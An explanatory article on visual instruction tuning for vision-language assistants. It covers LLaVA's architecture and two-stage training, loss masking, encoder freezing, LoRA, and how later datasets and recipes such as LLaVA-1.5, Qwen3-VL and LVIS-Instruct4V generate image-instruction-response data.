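# Visual instruction tuning: how image, instruction and response data shapes vision-language assistants

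## What is visual instruction tuning, and what problem did it solve?

Visual instruction tuning is a way of training a vision-language model, which is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Developers collect examples that each contain an image, an instruction and a response, and train the model to reproduce the responses. The aim is an assistant that lets a user upload a photograph of an open fridge and ask what to cook, or a chart and ask which year was the worst.

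The name comes from *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the April 2023 paper by Liu, Li and colleagues that introduced LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant). By December, Huang, Zhang and colleagues had enough follow-up work to survey in *Visual Instruction Tuning towards General-Purpose Multimodal Model*. They use the term for any training on triplets of visual input, instruction and output. The output is text for assistants, but it can also be a set of boxes around objects or an edited picture.

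Researchers still use this method. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes a two-stage version for Neuro-VL, a model for brain scans. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) uses triples of image, question and answer so that text-only models such as GLM-5.2 can use images.

### From predicting words to following instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is then a product of single steps, which Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on vision-language models, writes in this form:

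p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The model produces text by picking a token from this distribution, appending it to the text and repeating. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, developers adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the actual next token at each point in a vast body of text.

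Pretraining teaches a model a lot about language and the world, but it doesn't make the model reliably do what a user asks. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer or by more questions from the same quiz, and a pretrained model can plausibly continue either way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

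OpenAI's remedy began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a pretrained model to reproduce example responses. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the fine-tuning set covered about 13,000 prompts. A later phase trained the model on people's rankings of its outputs.

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many different tasks, each stated in ordinary language. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gave it this name in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They took 62 existing text datasets and wrote ten templates for each, so that labelled film reviews became requests such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" They then tested the model on kinds of task they had left out of training, because they hoped it would learn to follow new instructions rather than just perform the training tasks.

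Wei and colleagues rewrote research datasets that already had answers as instructions, while Ouyang and colleagues started mostly from prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's service. In a breakdown of those customers' prompts, 45.6% called for open-ended writing and only 3.5% for classification, a common task in research datasets. Visual instruction tuning adopted both approaches, and the difference between them affects what a tuned model learns to do.

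### How an image gets into a language model

Developers build a vision-language model on a pretrained language model, called the backbone, which has no input for pixels. Two further components turn a picture into the kind of input that the backbone already handles.

The vision encoder is a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of feature vectors, each a row of numbers that describes some part of the picture. Most encoders today cut the image into small square patches, as Vo explains, and then refine the vector for each patch using all the others. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this type of encoder produces 257 vectors, one for each patch and one for the whole image, and each vector contains 1,024 numbers.

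Those vectors have the wrong length for the backbone, and their numbers mean nothing to it. The connector, a small trained layer, maps them into the backbone's input space, the same space that holds the vectors for words. In LLaVA the connector is a single matrix W. If Z stands for the encoder's features, the mapped features are

H = W · Z

The mapped features are called visual tokens, though some authors, including Vo, already use that name for the encoder's output. These tokens enter the backbone alongside the word tokens of the user's question, "exactly as if they were token embeddings" (*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*). The model still predicts the next token, but the probabilities now also depend on the picture.

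Other connectors are more elaborate. In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built the Q-Former, a small network that condenses the encoder's hundreds of vectors into 32. Flamingo, a 2022 DeepMind model, feeds image information into extra layers inside the backbone instead of placing it in the input. But the plain arrangement of encoder, connector and language model prevailed. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) treats it as the prevalent design, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three modules in a family of open models with up to 235 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL's connector is a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token.

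### One training example

Liu and colleagues print a specimen of LLaVA's training data in full. Its parts are as follows.

- The image is a photograph of an underground car park, where three people are loading luggage into a black sport utility vehicle (SUV).
- The instruction is a question: "What challenges do these people face?"
- The response is a paragraph. It begins with the scene: a group of people outside a black SUV, with suitcases and backpacks around them. It then names the challenge, which is to fit all of the luggage into the vehicle, and infers from the number of bags that the group has a lot to carry. They may need to "strategize and arrange the luggage efficiently", it continues, and they should keep the passengers comfortable and the driver's view clear.

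A human-written caption for the same photograph reads, "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV." The caption is accurate, but it would be the same whatever anyone wanted to know, while the response answers a particular question. The response also goes beyond the visible scene by noting that a suitcase might later block the driver's view.

The same picture appears with other instructions. Short questions about the type of vehicle, where it is parked and what the people are doing each have a one-sentence answer, and a request for a detailed description has a three-paragraph answer that mentions a bicycle and the other parked cars. When a picture comes with several instructions and a different response to each, a model can reproduce the right response only by using the instruction. If the picture always came with the same text, the model could learn to produce that text from the picture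 alone.

GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, wrote these responses from captions and a list of object positions, without access to the photograph. Instructions and responses that an AI model writes in this way are called generated instruction data.

### The problem in early 2023

For most of its history, computer vision did not use instructions. Huang and colleagues recount that researchers built a separate model for each task and fixed the task in the design, so a user who wanted something else needed another model. A detector returned boxes around objects, a segmentation model returned a mask, and a captioning model returned a sentence.

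By early 2023 several groups had extended large language models to accept images, which could offer a more flexible interface. Examples include Salesforce's BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo, an open attempt to replicate DeepMind's unreleased Flamingo (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023). These models could caption a picture and answer many simple questions about it, but they were much less reliable at following requests that went beyond description.

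Liu and colleagues illustrated the gap with a photograph from OpenAI's GPT-4 report of a man ironing clothes on a yellow taxi in city traffic. GPT-4's published answer to "What is unusual about this image?" was that the man is ironing on a board attached to the roof of a moving taxi. LLaVA also identified the ironing on the back of a vehicle as unusual, and added that people usually iron at home, where it is safer. BLIP-2 output only "a man is sitting on the back of a yellow cab", and OpenFlamingo output "The man is drying his clothes on the hood of his car."

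Liu and colleagues conclude that BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo described the scene instead of following the instruction. That seems fair for BLIP-2, although its sentence also leaves out the ironing, so the model may have failed to detect what was unusual. OpenFlamingo's sentence is harder to classify. Drying clothes on a car is unusual, so the sentence could be an answer to the question that gets the image wrong.

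Another example from the same paper separates the two faults better. In a meme, chicken nuggets arranged like a world map appear with a line about how beautiful the earth looks from space. When asked to explain the meme in detail, BLIP-2 repeated the line almost word for word. It had evidently read the text in the picture, but it didn't explain the meme.

These models seem to have had some ability to follow instructions. Li and colleagues claimed this ability for BLIP-2 and printed selected conversations to show it. A few months later, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), who included several of the BLIP-2 researchers, called that model's instruction following "preliminary" in *InstructBLIP*.

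The ability probably came from the language model. One version of BLIP-2 uses FlanT5, which had already been instruction-tuned on text, and Li and colleagues kept its parameters fixed while they trained the connector on images paired with captions. BLIP-2 had therefore rarely been trained on images and instructions together.

Dai and colleagues gave much the same diagnosis, arguing that caption data are too limited to prepare a model for tasks that need more than a description. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MiniGPT-4*, met a more basic version of the problem. After they trained a connector on about five million pairs of images and short texts, their model sometimes repeated itself, broke off sentences or wrote irrelevant things. They compared this to GPT-3 before OpenAI tuned it on instructions, and concluded that their model also needed a second round of training, on examples of good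 answers.

### The first visual instruction datasets

In December 2022, before LLaVA, Xu, Shen and Huang (2022) extended text instruction tuning to images in *MultiInstruct*. They gathered 34 tasks from existing datasets, derived 28 more from them, and had two experts write five instructions for each of the 62. A typical instruction was to generate a caption for a given region of the image. They trained OFA, a general model for images and text that predates the practice of building on a large chat model. Their approach was that of Wei and colleagues with images added. As in the research datasets they came from, most tasks had a short answer that a program could mark as right or wrong.

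Liu and colleagues call their work the first attempt to extend instruction tuning to language and images, but MultiInstruct did this earlier. Their narrower claim, that they were the first to use GPT-4 to write this kind of instruction data, describes the novelty better. The 158,000 examples for their model, LLaVA, read like exchanges with a chatbot, and its backbone was Vicuna, an open chat model fine-tuned on conversations.

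MiniGPT-4 appeared in the same month. Zhu and colleagues connected BLIP-2's vision components to Vicuna and trained only the one layer between them. Their second round of training used about 3,500 detailed image descriptions. Their own model drafted these descriptions, and ChatGPT and human editors then corrected them. The set was much smaller than LLaVA's and less varied, since it contained only descriptions.

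InstructBLIP followed in May. Dai and colleagues returned to recasting existing datasets as instructions. They used 26 datasets, including LLaVA's generated data, and wrote 10 to 15 templates for most of them. Answers in the older datasets are often only a word or two long, so a model trained on them might learn to answer briefly even when not asked to. To prevent this, the templates for some of these datasets include words like "short" or "briefly", so that the model learns to give short answers when asked for them.

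### Three behaviours to watch

An assistant that answers whatever a user asks about a picture can fail in more ways than a captioning model can. Three behaviours matter most for judging the effects of visual instruction tuning.

Following instructions means carrying out the user's task within any limits the user sets on length, format or content. Refusing means declining requests that would lead to harm if fulfilled, while still answering harmless ones. Faithfulness to the image is the degree to which a response states only what the image supports. Content that the image contradicts or does not support, such as an absent object, is a hallucination.

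The list resembles an older one for text from Ouyang and colleagues, who wanted their models to be helpful, harmless and honest. As one check on honesty, they counted how often a model made things up in tasks where the output should contain only information from the input. For a vision-language model, that input includes the picture.

LLaVA's training examples were meant to teach the first of these behaviours. They consisted of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about everyday photographs, and none of these categories was designed to teach refusal. Liu and colleagues guarded against misuse with separate filters for users' text and uploaded images. They also listed hallucination among the known risks, with particular concern about medical use.

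A response can follow the user's instruction and still misdescribe the image. When a user asked LLaVA what was happening in the ironing photograph, it gave a full description, as requested, but described the man as holding "a portable ladder" where GPT-4 had reported an ironing board.

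## How is a model trained on images, instructions and responses?

To train LLaVA, developers give it a picture and an instruction, measure how much probability it assigns to the desired response, and adjust some of its parameters to raise that probability. Most later recipes keep this objective but differ in which parameters are trained, in what order and on how much data.

### From a picture to a prediction

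One question about the car park photograph is "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?", and the model learns to respond, "The image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV)." LLaVA processes this example in four steps.

1. The vision encoder g turns the picture X into features, Z = g(X). Each patch measures 14 by 14 pixels, so a 224-pixel picture has 16 × 16 = 256 of them. Liu and colleagues use only these 256 patch vectors and leave out the one for the whole image.
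2. The connector computes the visual tokens, H = W · Z. In the version with 13 billion parameters, each visual token consists of 5,120 numbers, so W has 1,024 × 5,120 entries, or about 5.2 million.
3. The 256 visual tokens join the instruction. During training they come before or after the first question, at random.
4. The backbone predicts the response one token at a time.

As with plain text, the probability of the whole response is a product of single steps, but each step now also depends on the picture and the instruction. For a single question and answer, it is

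p(A | X, Q) = pθ(a₁ | X, Q) × pθ(a₂ | X, Q, a₁) × … × pθ(aₙ | X, Q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Here Q is the instruction, A is the response, made up of tokens a₁ to aₙ, and θ is the set of parameters that training may change. During training, the earlier response tokens in each factor come from the example rather than from the model's own predictions, so the model can make all n predictions in a single pass.

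### Which tokens count

Training minimises a number called the loss. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, write the standard version as the negative logarithm of the probability above, which turns the product into a sum:

loss = −[log pθ(a₁ | X, Q) + log pθ(a₂ | X, Q, a₁) + … + log pθ(aₙ | X, Q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

The sum has a term for every response token and none for the picture or the instruction. Suppose each word, bracket and punctuation mark in the car park example is one token. (Real tokenizers split text a little differently, and LLaVA's sequences also include a system message and speaker labels, which don't count in the loss either.) The sequence, with the picture first, is as follows.

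| Part | Positions | Tokens | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 1–256 | 256 | No |
| Instruction | 257–266 | 10 | No |
| Response | 267–278 | 12 | Yes |
| Marker that ends the response | 279 | 1 | Yes |

Only 13 of the 279 tokens, less than 5%, count toward the loss. If the model gives "black" a probability of 0.5 where it is the correct next token, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it would add 4.6. The end marker counts toward the loss because the model also has to learn when to stop.

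Leaving tokens out of the loss is called masking. The masked tokens still affect training, because every prediction depends on them. When the model gives "black" too little probability, the correction passes back through the backbone to the visual tokens, then to W. The connector learns this way, although no example specifies what a visual token for a black car should look like. In a longer conversation, LLaVA computes the loss on every answer but masks the questions, and earlier answers become context for later ones.

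Masking the instruction is optional, and Zhou and colleagues compute the loss on the instruction tokens as well as the response, leaving out only stock phrases such as requests for a certain answer format. They hope that a model trained to predict questions from the picture will rely less on the words alone. Compared with standard training, their average scores rose by up to 17.6% on captioning but by only 0.2% to 1.5% on general questions about pictures.

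Developers must also decide how much weight to give long responses relative to short ones. For example, a dataset might contain a 4-token answer and a 400-token description. If each example contributes its average loss per token, the two examples count equally, but each token in the answer has 100 times the influence of a token in the description. Weighting every token equally instead gives the description 100 times the influence of the answer. A compromise is to multiply each example's average loss by the square root of its response length in tokens. This gives the answer a weight of 2 and the description a weight of 20, so the description has 10 times the influence.

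The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes switching to a square-root scheme of this kind to balance text against multimodal data. But in *VisionWeave* (2026), a recipe for the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8, training became unstable with square-root weights in the second of three stages, and the developers switched to counting every response token equally.

### LLaVA's two stages

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages and froze the vision encoder (left its parameters unchanged) in both. They adjusted only W in the first stage, then both W and the backbone in the second.

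| Setting | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parts | Connector | Connector and backbone |
| Examples | 595,000 captioned pictures | 158,000 instruction examples |
| Epochs (passes over the data) | 1 | 3 |
| Batch size (examples per update) | 128 | 32 |
| Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Time on eight A100 chips | Under 4 hours | Under 10 hours |

With these settings, the number of updates is 595,000 ÷ 128, or about 4,650, in stage one and 3 × 158,000 ÷ 32, or about 14,800, in stage two. Although the instruction dataset is smaller, training on it takes about three times as many updates, each with a learning rate 100 times lower.

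The stage-one images come from CC3M, a collection of web images with captions. Liu and colleagues filtered it by the noun phrases in the captions, skipping phrases that occurred fewer than three times and taking at most 100 captions for any very common phrase, to cover many concepts while limiting the set's size. They then paired each image with one of 11 requests for a brief description, such as "Describe the image concisely", and used the original caption as the response. Stage one therefore has the same format and loss as stage two, but all its instructions ask for a brief description.

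At the start of stage one, the connector W produces visual tokens that mean nothing to the backbone. If the backbone were trainable, it would adapt to this meaningless input and could lose some of what it learned from text. With the backbone frozen, only the connector adapts. Liu and colleagues compare the stage to training a visual tokenizer for the frozen language model.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* tests the value of stage one on ScienceQA, a set of about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions, some with pictures. For this test, stage two used ScienceQA's own training questions instead of the 158,000 chat examples. The model answered 90.92% of the 4,241 test questions correctly after both stages and 85.81% without stage one, a difference of about 217 answers. The gap is large, but it comes from one benchmark with a small training set of 12,726 questions. With much more data in stage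 two, the connector might learn equally well without stage one.

The model can answer some questions without the second stage. In a later example from the same group, a model with only first-stage training described a man's shirt as yellow in a full sentence, and answered "Yellow" when the prompt asked for a single word or phrase. Its language model, Vicuna, could already follow such requests in text.

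### What LLaVA-1.5 changed

Six months after LLaVA, the same group published *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which replaced the single matrix W with a two-layer network and raised the image resolution to 336 by 336 pixels. They also added academic datasets of questions about pictures, most of which have short answers. The resulting model, LLaVA-1.5, became a common starting point for later experiments.

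The changes were made one after another, and the model was tested on GQA, MME and MM-Vet after each. GQA questions have short answers. MME consists of yes-or-no questions about what a picture shows, with a maximum score of 2,000. MM-Vet consists of open-ended questions, and GPT-4 grades the responses.

| Cumulative change | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | – | 809.6 | 25.5 |
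| + VQAv2, a large question-answering dataset | 47.0 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| + a prompt that states the answer format | 46.8 | 1323.8 | 26.3 |
| + two-layer connector | 47.3 | 1355.2 | 27.8 |
| + questions that need outside knowledge or reading | 50.0 | 1377.6 | 29.6 |
| + questions about regions of the picture | 50.3 | 1426.5 | 30.8 |
| + 336-pixel resolution | 51.4 | 1450 | 30.3 |
| + GQA's own training data | 62.0 | 1469.2 | 30.7 |
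| + ShareGPT, text-only conversations | 62.0 | 1510.7 | 31.1 |
| + backbone with 13 billion parameters | 63.3 | 1531.3 | 36.1 |

The new connector added only 31 of the 722 points gained on MME. Adding VQAv2 contributed 387, and the format prompt, "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", another 127. Some of this gain probably came from a change in how the model answered rather than in what it could recognize in images, since the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to any yes-or-no question. The GQA score rose by more than ten points when the model was trained on GQA's own images. On the open questions of MM-Vet, the largest gain came from the bigger backbone. Because the changes are cumulative, the gain attributed to each might differ if they were made in another order.

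Liu and colleagues also argue that the backbone needs to be trainable in the second stage. InstructBLIP, which trains only its Q-Former during instruction tuning, answered just "yes" when a user asked whether a picture was unusual and requested a detailed explanation. They blame this partly on prompts that left the answer format unclear, and they doubt that a small connector can control the length of the backbone's responses. Their explanation is plausible, but InstructBLIP also differs from their model in its data and connector.

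The final recipe uses 558,000 captioned pictures in stage one and 665,000 instruction examples in stage two, for one epoch each. The batch sizes are 256 and 128, so the stages have about 2,180 and 5,200 updates. The paper describes all settings except the first-stage learning rate as unchanged from LLaVA, but the original LLaVA paper reports batch sizes of 128 and 32 and three epochs for the second stage. Anyone reproducing the models would need to check which settings the code uses.

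Training at higher resolution takes more computing time. At 336 pixels a picture has 24 × 24 = 576 patches, so the backbone processes 2.25 times as many visual tokens as at 224 pixels, and training took about twice as long. For still higher resolutions, Liu and colleagues built a variant that cuts a picture into up to six tiles of 224 pixels and encodes each separately. The variant also encodes a shrunken copy of the whole picture, because the tiles alone don't give the backbone an overall view. Adding the copy raised the MM-Vet score from 31.9 to 35.1. Six tiles and the copy produce 7 × 256 = 1,792 visual tokens, before the removal of any that cover only padding.

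*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses this approach, combining a shrunken copy of the image with up to eight overlapping crops in training and up to 24 at inference. It then pools each two-by-two block of patches into one vector to limit the number of tokens.

### Open recipes in 2025 and 2026

Current models are still trained on images, instructions and responses, but often only after far more multimodal training than LLaVA had. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) summarises the usual sequence: train a vision encoder or use an existing one, align the connector, tune all parts on instructions, and finish with reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores for its own outputs. The report includes LLaVA among the models that broadly follow this sequence, although LLaVA's training left the encoder unchanged and included no reinforcement learning.

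The early stages have grown much larger since LLaVA. Qwen3-VL's developers also began by training only the connector, but on about 67 billion tokens, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. LLaVA's first stage used about 152 million visual tokens (595,000 images × 256 tokens each) and some short captions, so Qwen3-VL's was several hundred times larger. Qwen3-VL's developers then trained the whole model, including the encoder, in three more stages of about 1 trillion, 1 trillion and 100 billion tokens. Over these stages they raised the maximum training sequence length from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens, enough for long documents and videos.

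The supervised fine-tuning that follows uses only about 1.2 million examples, less than twice as many as LLaVA-1.5 used. A third of the examples are text-only. The model makes one pass with sequences of up to 32,000 tokens and a second with sequences of up to 256,000. It then learns from the outputs of stronger models, using text alone, and finally goes through reinforcement learning.

The boundary between pretraining and instruction tuning is also less clear than it was in 2023. Qwen3-VL's pretraining data already include questions about pictures and examples of an agent following instructions. The model has therefore seen many instructions with images before fine-tuning, which makes the effect of the 1.2 million fine-tuning examples hard to separate from that of pretraining.

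Other open recipes add stages in different places.

- *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) keeps a first stage on 558,000 pairs but inserts a "mid-training" stage of up to 85 million examples before the instruction data.
- Clark and colleagues start Molmo2 on captioning and on pointing at objects. They then fine-tune it on images, videos and text together, and end with a short stage on long inputs. Their fine-tuning mixture has about 9.3 million examples, of which nearly 1 million are text-only, to preserve the model's language skills. They also weight tokens differently by task, since their new video captions average 924 words while many other answers are very short.
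- *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) splits supervised fine-tuning in two. The first part has nine text examples for every multimodal one, to build reasoning ability, and the second brings in more visual data.
- *Mage-VL* (2026), from Microsoft, has no connector-only stage. The model starts on about 350 million captioned images and 4.2 million short videos, and then moves to about 54 million image-instruction examples.

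These reports don't establish that all this data is necessary. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on a random half of its instruction data, it kept more than 98% of its performance. But that experiment varied only the instruction data, and most of the growth since has been in data for earlier training stages. Newer models also handle video, long documents and more languages.

### Freezing or training the vision encoder

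Freezing the encoder saves memory and computation, and training can't damage its features. But if those features lack some detail of the image, the connector and backbone can't recover it.

Developers have unfrozen the encoder at different points. According to Vo, the original Qwen-VL's developers trained the encoder in the first stage, while the backbone was frozen, and then froze the encoder for supervised fine-tuning. *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a gradual approach in which the connector is trained alone, then together with the encoder while the backbone stays frozen, and a third stage adds broader tasks. The resulting encoder is the starting point for the rest of the model's training.

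The choice between freezing and training the encoder can matter a great deal for reading text hidden in the coarse shapes of an image, which people can do by squinting. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (October 2026), Peng, Huang and colleagues tested this task on 1,076 images from a content-moderation system. Before any tuning, Qwen3.5-9B scored 26.50 out of 100 for transcribing the hidden text. Three epochs of supervised fine-tuning raised its score to only 27.29 with the encoder frozen, but to 72.47 with the encoder trained as well.

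The paper's measurements on the untuned model help explain the gap. A simple classifier could tell from the encoder's features, with near-perfect accuracy, whether a picture contained hidden text, but it was much worse at telling which character was there. The features therefore carried only a weak signal of what the text was.

In another training method from the same study, the model learned to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself that also received a shrunken picture and the correct answer. Training only the language side gave 29.25, training only the encoder 71.12, and training everything 88.61. Most of the improvement therefore required changing the encoder, but the best result required changing the language side too.

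In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, freezing the encoder didn't protect the model's other abilities well. On DocVQA, a test of questions about documents, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 95.93 to 50.39 with the encoder frozen and to 64.73 with it trained. On AI2D, which tests understanding of diagrams, the model lost nothing with the encoder frozen and about one point with it trained. The experiment used only 5,905 training prompts, most of them from a narrow task, so these results may not generalize to a broad instruction mixture.

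On more ordinary tasks, training the encoder instead of freezing it can make almost no difference. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) compares the two options for Qwen3-VL-8B on six benchmarks of mathematics, everyday questions and object recognition. With separate training stages for perception and reasoning, the average score was 68.63% with a frozen encoder and 68.42% with a trained one. With a single merged stage, training the encoder helped slightly, raising the average from 66.88% to 67.74%. Qwen3-VL's encoder had already been jointly trained on about two trillion tokens, so its features were probably good enough for these benchmarks. The hidden-text images, by contrast, needed information that the features barely contained.

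### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes every number in the parts being trained. This takes a lot of memory, because common optimizers store two further values for each trainable parameter, on top of its current correction. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper alternative. It freezes a weight matrix M and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

M′ = M + (α / r) · B · A

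If M has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank r of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The constant α scales the product BA. After training, developers can add the scaled product to M once, so the finished model is no slower than before.

LoRA limits the change to each matrix to a rank of at most r, while full fine-tuning can change the matrix in any way. A small rank may be enough to adjust a model's style or teach a narrow task, but a large and varied dataset may need a higher rank.

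Visual instruction tuning often applies LoRA to one part of a model and fully trains or freezes the others. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) follows the LLaVA-1.5 recipe but trains the connector in full and adds LoRA to a frozen backbone. *Read Before You Use* (2026) applies LoRA with a rank of 16 and an α of 32 to the backbones of two Qwen3-VL models and freezes the encoder and connector, partly to cut costs and preserve the visual features. This setup would probably fail on the hidden-text images, where even full fine-tuning of the language side gained less than one point.

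## Where do the instructions and responses come from?

In early 2023 the web had many captioned images but few paired with varied instructions and good responses. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the time it takes to make such examples and the difficulty of defining the task for crowd workers. They had GPT-4 write the text instead. Later datasets also use labels from earlier research, models that take the image as input, and people's spoken descriptions.

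### How GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's data

Liu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text, so they chose photographs from COCO, a public collection in which people had already captioned every picture and marked the objects in it. The procedure has four steps.

1. Turn the picture into text. The text consists of captions and a list of bounding boxes, each with an object's name and the corners of a rectangle around it. One entry for the car park photograph is "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]". The numbers are fractions of the picture's width and height, so this person stands right of centre and takes up about 9% of the width and 45% of the height.
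2. Add a few complete examples for GPT-4 to imitate. Liu and colleagues wrote these by hand, and they are the only new human writing in the process.
3. Have GPT-4 write an instruction and a response, in the tone of an assistant that is looking at the picture.
4. Remove the captions and boxes, and attach the photograph. LLaVA has to produce from pixels what GPT-4 produced from annotations.

The result was 158,000 examples of three types.

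- **Conversations (58,000)** contain several questions about what the objects are, how many there are, what they are doing and where they are. GPT-4 was to include only questions with definite answers. Split into single questions, the conversations yield about 256,000, or between four and five each.
- **Detailed descriptions (23,000)** answer a request drawn at random from a prepared list.
- **Complex reasoning (77,000)** goes beyond the visible content, as in the question about the challenges that the people with the luggage face.

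Most of the car park description comes from the annotations. One caption mentions a black vehicle, another an underground parking area and a third a trip. The positions of the three people probably come from the boxes, and the advice about the driver's view comes from GPT-4's general knowledge. The captions conflict about the vehicle, which is a van in one and an SUV in others. GPT-4 wrote "SUV" but had no way to check which was right.

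GPT-4 had no information about the colour of a suitcase, the make of the car or the text on a sign unless an annotator had recorded it. Asking only for questions with definite answers discourages guessing, but it doesn't supply the missing facts. *To See is to Believe* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) includes several LLaVA examples in which GPT-4 got such details wrong, including colours and locations.

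### Other ways to produce a response

The main methods differ in what the response is based on and in what each new example costs.

| Method | Basis of the response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recast academic datasets | Existing human labels | Writing instructions for each task |
| Text-only model | Captions and object boxes | One or more model calls per example |
| Model with image input | The picture, sometimes with annotations | Model calls that include the picture |
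| Generation in stages | Annotations, then rewriting and checking | Several model calls per example |
| Human speech or writing | The picture | A person's time for every picture |

Academic datasets are easy to convert into instruction data because people have already labelled the pictures. InstructBLIP converted 26 datasets. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) aimed for more variety in *Vision-Flan* and assembled 187 tasks with 1,664,261 examples. Two senior PhD students found the datasets, and seven computer science graduate students, chosen from 21 candidates, processed them and wrote the instructions.

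The team also derived new tasks from old labels. For instance, they turned COCO's object boxes into questions about which of several listed objects appears in the picture, with wrong options taken from other pictures. They solved 20 examples of each new task by hand and accepted the task only if their answers matched the labels. They took at most 10,000 examples per task to stop large datasets from dominating. A smaller version has about 1,000 examples per task and 186,000 in total, according to *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026).

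The drawback is that labels are short. In Vision-Flan, the response to one question about a radiology image is "Yes", and the response to a request for an aircraft's manufacturer is "British Aerospace". Some developers now use a model to lengthen such answers. *Youtu-VL* (2026) describes prompting a strong vision-language model to analyze the image and expand one-word answers from open datasets into paragraphs of description and reasoning.

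By late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V could take images as input. Wang and colleagues gave it 110,000 COCO photographs with bounding boxes from LVIS, a more detailed set of annotations for the same photographs. GPT-4V wrote a conversation and a description for each one, producing a dataset of 220,000 examples called LVIS-Instruct4V. Words for position, number, size, colour, material and shape are more common in this dataset than in LLaVA's data.

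Wang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on their conversations instead of LLaVA's generated examples. LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet test open-ended answers, and POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture.

| Test | 7B, LLaVA data | 7B, LVIS-Instruct4V | 13B, LLaVA data | 13B, LVIS-Instruct4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 |
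| MME | 1510.7 | 1472.9 | 1531.3 | 1572.0 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 84.0 | 85.9 | 85.3 |

The open-ended scores rose by four to seven points, but POPE fell slightly for both model sizes. Giving the data-writing model the image evidently didn't make the trained model better at identifying which objects were present. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the image, because the new data came from a newer model with better annotations. A cleaner test would have GPT-4V write the same examples with and without the image.

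*FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) describes how ShareGPT4V's developers collected 100,000 captions from GPT-4V, then used a second model, ShareCaptioner, to expand the set to 1.2 million. This reduced the number of calls to GPT-4V, which is expensive, but it also means that most of the captions come from GPT-4V only indirectly.

ComVint is a set of 32,000 examples designed to have harder instructions. To build it, Du, Guo and colleagues (*What Makes for Good Visual Instructions?*, 2023) started with richly annotated pictures, such as those whose five captions totalled at least 700 characters. GPT-4 wrote a reasoning question from the annotations and then made it more complex, usually in one or two rounds. ChatGPT compared the result with the annotations and rejected it if the two contradicted each other. Finally, ChatGPT turned some questions into yes-or-no or multiple-choice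 form.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 separately on each of LLaVA's three types of example. Its average score rose from 27.0 to 33.5 after training on the reasoning examples, but fell to 21.4 after the conversations and 17.8 after the descriptions. The researchers conclude that more complex instructions are more useful.

Answer format is another possible explanation. The average includes two parts of MME, in which each picture has two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The score is the share of pictures for which the model answers both correctly, so random guessing would score 25% and always answering "yes" would score 0%. After training on another dataset, LRV, MiniGPT-4 scored only 3.1% on MME's perception questions, although its score on the multiple-choice test SEED-Bench rose from 43.3% to 50.9%. A model that scores so far below chance probably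 tends to give one answer or ignore the format. Training on ComVint's yes-or-no questions could correct this without improving reasoning.

PixMo, a 2024 collection of datasets from the Allen Institute for AI, relies more on people. For its main caption set, annotators described each picture aloud, because people speak faster than they type. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model edited the transcripts into captions. This takes human time for every picture, but the content comes from someone who has looked at it rather than from another vision-language model.

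### The largest open collections

Many developers publish their models' parameters but not the instruction data, and *V-GIFT* (2026) gives Qwen-VL as an example. Research on the data therefore depends on open collections, which have grown from LLaVA's 158,000 examples to tens of millions.

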